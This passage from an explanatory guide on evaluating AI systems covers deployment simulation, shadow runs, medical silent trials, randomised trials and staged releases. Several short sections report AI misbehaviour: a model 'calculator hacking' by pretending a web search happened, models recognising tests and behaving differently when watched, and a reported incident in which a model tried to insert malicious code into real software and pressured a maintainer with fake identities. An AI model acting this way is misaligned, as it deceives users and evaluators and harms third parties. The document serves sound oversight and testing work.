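| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

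### Comparing the forecasts with simpler methods

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Nine of the harmful-content categories appear in both Challenging Prompts and Deployment Simulation. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

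This is encouraging, but the comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test could not indicate a direction of change. The researchers also could not tell which 13 changes were large until after release. Over all 27 changes, the score was 20 to 16.

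An even simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay the same. To compare forecasts with this baseline, the researchers used a score that is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. If *K* of *N* replies show the behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*.

For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p*-value 0.66). On a simpler measure, the ratio between forecast and outcome, it was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where the previous rate was already close. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change little, so it is sensible to investigate the large changes the simulation predicts rather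 than rely on every rate it forecasts.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures. In the final analysis, the April forecasts beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts with a *p*-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because of the late corrections. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline, but with only nine categories in one comparison and 20 in the other, such a test could easily miss a real advantage.

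### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that the rate would stay at its previous level of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

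To find out what went wrong, they separated two sources of error. Environment error arises when the simulation runs the model differently from how the live service runs it. Input error arises when users of the new model send different messages from users of the old one. After a release, a tester can measure both by replaying the new model's own conversations.

Suppose the benefits office replays March's questions and forecasts that an update will get 2.4% of replies wrong. In April, with the update live, advisers find that 3.5% of replies are wrong. The office then replays April's questions and finds an error rate of 3.0%. Ignoring chance variation, the change in questions accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the gap, and the difference between the replay and the live service accounts for the other 0.5.

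For GPT-5.4, the worst forecasts were wrong mainly because the simulated environment differed from the live one. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. If they are right, the method should improve, but only forecasts for later models can confirm it.

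Replaying the most recent conversations may also reduce input error, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next. However, OpenAI also adjusted its instructions during those periods, which could explain some of the variation.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the automatic search can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it in simulated conversations before that release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so this single success is weak evidence that the search would find subtler ones.

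### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. To see how obvious different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified between 99% and 100% of traditional tests, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

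The classifier relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, so the researchers also searched the written reasoning that GPT-5.2 produced before its replies. This reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of runs in a set of scheming tests. In the scheming tests, a monitoring model also more often classified such thoughts as having affected GPT-5.2's behaviour. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

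In every simulated conversation in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued from its own earlier replies. A new model has to continue a conversation that an older one began, which could give it another clue that it is being tested. Even so, recorded messages are clearly harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The office can easily apply this by using real residents' messages, such as "lodger moved in last wk do i lose my housing money", instead of items such as "Resident A is self-employed and has one lodger. Is she eligible?", which reads like an exam question.

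### Replaying systems that act

Replay is harder when a system takes actions as well as writing text. An AI agent that edits files or sends messages may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on what the earlier ones changed. Testers often can't restore the files and websites to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model use the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

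Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent running on GPT-5.4, replacing that model with GPT-5.5. They had another language model imitate the agent's tools. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the program files from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent made the same tool call as the old one, it could receive the recorded response.

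To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the imitating model's instructions to do well on this task, and they used only sessions for which they had the complete program files, so other agents may be harder to simulate. For the benefits assistant, which mainly looks up rules, a frozen copy of the database is simpler and more reliable than an imitation.

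Tests need to be isolated from outsiders, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 illustrates. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring of its tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. A chat assistant poses much less danger, but its test version still shouldn't be able to email residents or change their claims.

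### Privacy and public substitutes

Replay requires storing and reusing what people wrote, which in a benefits office includes their incomes, illnesses and family troubles. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It automatically removed identifying details before the analysis and published only totals. The researchers also left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files, so their rates don't cover all use of ChatGPT.

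The same precautions can distort the office's results. Leaving out everyone who attached a tenancy agreement removes many of the hardest housing questions, and blanking out every number removes the income on which the right answer depends. The office can preserve more of each question by replacing names and addresses with invented ones while keeping amounts and the gaps between dates. Unusual circumstances can still identify someone, so the office should limit who can see the replay.

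Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

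*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tools and long tasks than for the others, a large weakness that the average hides. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor could use such data for a rough check on ordinary chat, but not on an agent that works for hours.

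### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can show only failures that its recorded messages trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rarer dangers. Testers can also replay more of the risky conversations and correct the estimated failure rate with importance weights, as described earlier, but this fails if the new model has an ability that nobody could use in the recorded conversations.

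A small office can usually replay more messages than its staff can check. A replay of three months of questions, about 130,000 messages, would include about 65 cases of the fault that affects self-employed residents with lodgers, but advisers would probably miss it because they could not read enough of the replies.

### From replay to shadow run

A shadow run can reveal some of the problems that a replay misses. The office copies each incoming question to the assistant, stores the reply where residents can't see it, and lets an adviser answer as usual. The questions are current, and the assistant has to handle busy hours, slow database searches and missing records. On the first Monday after a rule change, for example, the database might respond so slowly that the assistant answers without looking up the rule. A replay on a quiet test server probably wouldn't reveal this failure.

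The adviser shouldn't see the assistant's reply before she writes her own, because it might influence hers. Her reply may also be wrong, so when the two disagree, a second adviser should judge both without knowing who wrote which. The second adviser should also check a random sample of the replies that agree, because the adviser and the assistant may have made the same mistake.

Hospitals have used this method for years and usually call it a silent trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they had trained to read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predict which would need surgery for a blockage. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

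The model's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified all 523 kidneys as blocked. Doctors never saw the predictions, so no child had an unnecessary operation because of them.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the blockages were distributed differently between left and right kidneys. Adjusting for both raised the AUC to only 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Because the team had used the first silent trial to find this fix, it retrained the model and ran a second trial on new patients, where the AUC was 0.91. Testing on the original images could not have revealed the problem, because they were all JPEGs.

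### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers outside the company tested the model and found that it was poor at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, and that its risk scores didn't match how often sepsis occurred. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several such external tests.

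One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's warnings may partly have reflected that suspicion. A silent trial can detect this if the tester counts only warnings that came before the doctors acted.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems:

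| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. But the same score means different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Staff would still see many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts to deal with for each case caught that develops within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

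After the switch, only the old version ran silently, while the new one sent alerts to staff. This may have made the new version look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert would then look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions silently would have avoided this effect, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

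### Reactions that a shadow run leaves out

Hiding a system's outputs prevents people's reactions from affecting the measurements, but it also means testers can't observe those reactions. A silent trial of a sepsis model can measure how many alerts the model would send, but not whether nurses would start ignoring them after repeated false alarms, whether doctors would treat patients earlier, or whether more patients would survive.

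Researchers sometimes neglect even what they could learn about the workplace from a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, far fewer checked outputs against what had happened to patients on site, and relatively few discussed how people would use the system. Hospitals had no formal guidelines for running these trials.

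In the benefits office, the residents' missing reactions could matter as much as the assistant's own mistakes. Suppose a shadow run correctly shows that 3.5% of the assistant's replies are wrong. If every wrong reply misleads its reader, and residents also misunderstand 4% of the right replies, about 7.4% of questions will leave a resident with the wrong idea. The shadow run can't reveal the additional 3.9 points, because residents read only the adviser's replies. It also can't show how they would have answered if the assistant had asked about a lodger, or whether they would ask different questions once they knew a machine was replying.

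## Trials with real users and real outcomes

To learn how residents react to the assistant, the office has to let some of them use it and compare their results with those of similar people who don't. The office should choose these users at random. If residents chose for themselves, those who chose the assistant might have simpler problems than those who telephoned, and would then do better for that reason. The richest evidence from such trials comes from medicine, where researchers have tested language models with patients and clinicians.

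### What to compare the system with

The control group should have whatever people would use if the system didn't exist. For the benefits assistant, that means the office's help pages and telephone line. Giving the control group no help would make the assistant look better than it is, and giving them an hour with an expert would make it look worse, since the office can't offer that to everyone.

The office plans a test in which at least 45 of 50 residents must name the right next step, but the test has no control group. If 46 residents succeed, the office will know that people understand the replies, but not whether the help pages would have worked just as well.

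More comparisons are possible when staff use the system. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists physicians against a model, physicians with and without a model, and a model alone against a model with physicians. The results can differ widely, because a model that beats physicians may still add little when they use it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. In a similar trial, the office should record whether each of the assistant's replies was right, so that it can measure separately how much wrong replies mislead its advisers.

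### Whom to randomise

Randomising individual residents gives the most information for a given number of people. It works badly if the same adviser serves both groups, because an adviser who learns the lodger rule from the assistant will still know it when she works without the assistant. In that case, the office can randomise advisers or whole branches instead.

| Whom chance assigns | Suits | Main weakness |
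|---|---|---|
| Residents | An assistant that residents use themselves | People in the two groups may share its advice |
| Advisers | A tool for staff | Colleagues learn from each other |
| Branches | A change to how a whole branch works | A city has few branches, and they differ |

Larger units also make a trial less precise. Outcomes for residents who see the same adviser are correlated, which multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of residents per adviser and ρ is the correlation. The planners of a Kenyan trial described below assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. Even so, 9,000 patients would give only as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. If the office compared just two branches, it couldn't separate the assistant's effect from other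 differences between the branches, however many residents took part.

Spillover occurs when the system affects people in the control group. Suppose 60% of residents normally submit a correct claim and the assistant raises this to 70%. If a fifth of the control group get the assistant's advice from a neighbour and benefit just as much, the control group's rate rises to 62%. The trial measures a gain of 8 points instead of 10, and detecting the smaller gain requires over 50% more people. Spillover can also happen without any contact between residents. If the assistant handles half of the simple questions, telephone queues get shorter and the control group gets better service too. Randomising by branch reduces both kinds of spillover.

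### Which outcome to measure

The primer describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more, such as deaths, which have many other causes. In the benefits office, the assistant's reply most directly affects whether people name the right next step, less directly whether they submit a correct claim, and least directly whether they keep their home.

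Important outcomes also tend to be rare, which makes a trial much larger. To detect a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, multiplied by the design effect if the trial randomises clusters. Detecting a rise in correct claims from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 residents per group. Detecting a fall in the share who lose their homes from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800.

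Satisfaction is easy to measure but can mislead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.9% of patients at Kenyan clinics who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. This is presumably because many patients in the first group got the medicine they wanted. A resident may likewise be pleased with a reply that wrongly promises her money.

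The office should choose one main outcome before the trial. It should also use intention to treat, which means counting every resident in the group she was randomly assigned to, even if she never opened the chat window. Otherwise, the assistant's group would contain only people willing to use it, and the comparison would no longer be between randomly assigned groups.

### What 1,298 people achieved with a chatbot

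In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. The conditions behind the scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

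The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used a chatbot, and chose the right level of care about as often. Without a control group, the researchers would have known that people with a chatbot did worse than the models alone, but not that they might have done better with a search engine.

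In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score on the full scenarios. One reason is that people left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, though in 7 of those the person added more later.

People also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' replies. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose little better than at random. The models' advice was inconsistent too. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

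Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Several models scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered the matching scenario correctly. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A tester who replaces people with a language model to save money may therefore miss the problems that a user trial is meant to find.

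Nobody in the study was ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more carefully, or less carefully if they are frightened.

### Two sets of reviewers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker, who has less training than a physician, examined each patient and wrote a care plan. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. The physician then judged both plans without knowing which was written before the model's comments and which after.

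This paired design needs no second group of patients and avoids differences between groups. But no health worker revised a plan without the model's comments, so the study cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of a second look at the plan. If a second look alone helps, the study overstates the model's contribution.

The study covered 660 visits. For the first few weeks, physicians always saw the original plan first because of a software error, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the blinded judgements. About 450 of these had complete ratings. The researchers also asked academic physicians who had not met the patients to review the written records of 59 cases, chosen because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

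| Who judged | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, about 450 visits | 64% | −0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| On-site physicians, 59 selected visits | 93% | −3.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 visits | 63% | −15.8 points | 4.4 points |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement, while the on-site physicians saw little or none. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they cover the same patients, but with only 59 cases, the size of the disagreement is uncertain. The health workers were more enthusiastic than either group, reporting that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits.

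It isn't obvious which physicians were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have given more weight to future risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the model's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. The comments therefore prevented some unnecessary tests and led to others, but helped detect hardly any additional illness.

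Part of the explanation is that the model gave both good and bad advice, and the health workers couldn't reliably tell which was which. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. An organisation that relies on staff to filter out bad advice should test whether they can do so.

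### One product in Kenya, studied twice

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error per 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared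 with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

The tool had less effect at first. In the control group it ran without showing its alerts, as in a silent trial, so the researchers could count the red alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a serious problem still flagged. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate in the group with the tool fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The later figure measures the tool and the coaching together, so a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller reduction.

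The raters also judged notes rather than patients. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than the control group's, so some of the apparent errors in the control group may have been things that clinicians did but didn't write down. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), measured what happened to patients. It was a randomised trial covering 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and 9,691 patients. The researchers randomised the officers rather than the patients because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians decided which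 cases counted as treatment failures. Treatment failures included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' officers had the tool.

Documentation improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result points towards a benefit even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

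### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The trial randomised officers, and each officer sees many patients at a few clinics, so the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the group with the tool and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse.

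An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients attend the first clinic, where failures are more common. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

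Something similar probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each was very uncertain. The adjusted figure therefore deserves more weight than the raw one, but it still depends on a statistical model based on only 196 treatment failures. Assigning half of the officers within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study, reduces such imbalances. The benefits office should do the same with advisers in each branch.

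### What the Kenyan trial leaves open

The trial did not find a significant benefit, but it does not rule one out. The researchers' estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial would need about 40,000 patients, four times as many as took part, according to the formula above with the trial's assumed design effect of 1.5. For hospital admissions and deaths, simulations put the number needed above 100,000, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

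Several things may have hidden part of any benefit. Officers in both groups worked side by side, and in the earlier study one clinician had noticed that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from it. Penda's clinics had regular audits and feedback, so they may have had less room for improvement than clinics elsewhere. Officers also often didn't take the tool's advice. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed it fully in 20% and ignored it in 23%.

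These are reasons for uncertainty, but they don't show that the tool works. Its safety is also uncertain. The reviewers linked no death or hospital admission to the tool, but only 31 patients across both groups died or went to hospital, too few to detect a rare harm.

The trial still gives a clinic a much narrower range of possibilities to consider when deciding whether to buy the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool, though the researchers looked at costs only after the trial. A modest benefit might justify that price, but the clinic shouldn't expect treatment failures to fall as much as errors did in the first study.

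### Are the benchmarks badly built?

Researchers disagree about why good offline scores lead to disappointing results. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, blame what benchmarks measure. Drawing on 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, they argue that benchmarks replace the quality that matters with one that is easy to score, mistake performance at one moment for lasting ability, and hide failures for particular groups in an average. They would instead measure utility, the change in what a person can do because of the system:

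*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before).

*C* is a list of measures, such as the quality of decisions and how much a person remembers. "Before" can mean a person's ability before first using the system or their present ability without it. An adviser might answer more questions with the assistant than without it, but know fewer rules by heart than she did a year earlier. A simple comparison with last year would also count anything she learned from experience as an effect of the assistant, so the office would need a control group to use the first meaning.

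Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reply that even a well-built benchmark rests on assumptions about how people will use the system. Some are "task assumptions", for example that users will describe their problem completely in one message. Testers can check these against real conversations and improve the benchmark. Others are "outcome assumptions" about what people do after they get the system's advice, such as whether they follow it, and no benchmark can check these.

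Raman and colleagues used the data from Bean and colleagues to estimate how much each kind matters:

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model with a participant's single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Model in a conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two losses come from task assumptions and the third from outcome assumptions, so a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap. This split comes from one study, and the researchers don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. Benchmarks are also less self-sufficient than the split suggests, because the figures in the middle two rows required messages from real participants. When Bean and colleagues used simulated patients instead, the results were misleading.

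The two positions are compatible. Mondal and Bhardwaj are right that an exam score is a poor measure of helpfulness, and Raman and colleagues are right that rewriting the exam can't show what a patient does after reading the answer. Raman and colleagues sensibly propose that testers first list a benchmark's assumptions, then check the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations, and save randomised trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most and haven't yet been tested. For the benefits office, the most important of these is probably that a resident who reads a correct reply will act on it.

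### Can people do better than the offline score?

An offline test could also underestimate how well a system works in real use, for example if it scores only the first reply and penalises the model for asking useful questions. Users can also catch mistakes. Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from a model's error.

None of the four medical studies contains a clear case of this, but the comparison with MedQA comes nearest. In four of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, people chose the right level of care at least as often as the model answered the related exam questions correctly. Three of those four involved Command R+. But the exam questions tested medical knowledge, so the model's score was hardly a prediction of how well people would choose a level of care. When people named conditions, which is closer to what the exam tests, they scored below the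 model's exam result in all 30 combinations.

This doesn't mean offline scores are too optimistic everywhere. Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases illustrate failures, so they can't show how often good results followed a good score. The gap also depends on the task. In the study by Bean and colleagues, it was about 60 percentage points for naming a condition but about 12 for choosing the level of care. For Llama 3, the level-of-care gap was small enough to be due to chance. An office therefore can't correct an offline score by subtracting a standard amount.

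### Slow trials and outdated models

The strongest practical objection to trials is that they are slow and expensive, and that the models have often been replaced by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Current models are much stronger and may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the figures from these studies are not a reliable basis for predicting how people will do with a model released this autumn.

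However, a stronger model fixes only some of the problems these trials found. It can't use a symptom the patient never mentions, and it can't make a clinician follow an alert. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with users or only widen the gap between the two. The old trials can't settle this, which is a reason to test new models with people.

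Trials can also be faster than their publication dates suggest. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, not counting the work of the researchers and doctors. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks. Most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis, review and publication. An organisation testing its own system can skip much of that.

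The benefits office could assign 400 volunteers at random to the assistant or the help pages, give each a realistic problem, and ask what they would do next. If 70% of the group using the help pages choose correctly, 200 people in each group are enough to detect a rise to about 82% with 80% power. The office could have the result within a few weeks, while the supplier's model is probably still in use. Finding out whether more residents receive the money they are entitled to would take longer, and the assistant may have changed by then.

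## Releasing in stages and catching regressions

A trial with volunteers takes weeks, and the benefits office may have to judge an update every month. For most updates, it can test during the release instead, giving the new version to a small share of residents first and to more of them as long as the results stay good. Engineers call the small first stage a canary and use it to catch regressions (losses of quality caused by a change) before they reach everyone. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, reports that changes to software or its configuration trigger most of the company's incidents.

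### The procedure

1. Test the way back. On a quiet evening, staff switch to the new version and back again, and check that the old version can still read conversations that the new one has stored.
2. Write down the measures to watch and the result on each that will stop the release.
3. Assign 5% of residents at random to the new version. The others keep the old version and serve as the comparison group.
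4. Wait for a set period, however good the first hours look.
5. If no measure has crossed its limit, raise the share to 50%, wait again and compare quality.
6. Give the new version to everyone, but keep the old one ready for a few weeks.

The office should assign each resident to one version, rather than assigning each message separately, because each reply affects the next question. If the new version omits a question about a lodger and the old version handles the resident's next message, the office may attribute the error to the old version.

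Both groups have to use the service at the same time. Comparing this week with last week is simpler but less reliable, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measure, according to Google. If the release falls on 1 April, when new benefit rates take effect, both versions will probably make more mistakes. Staff also need separate figures for each version. If 20% of requests fail in a version that handles 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

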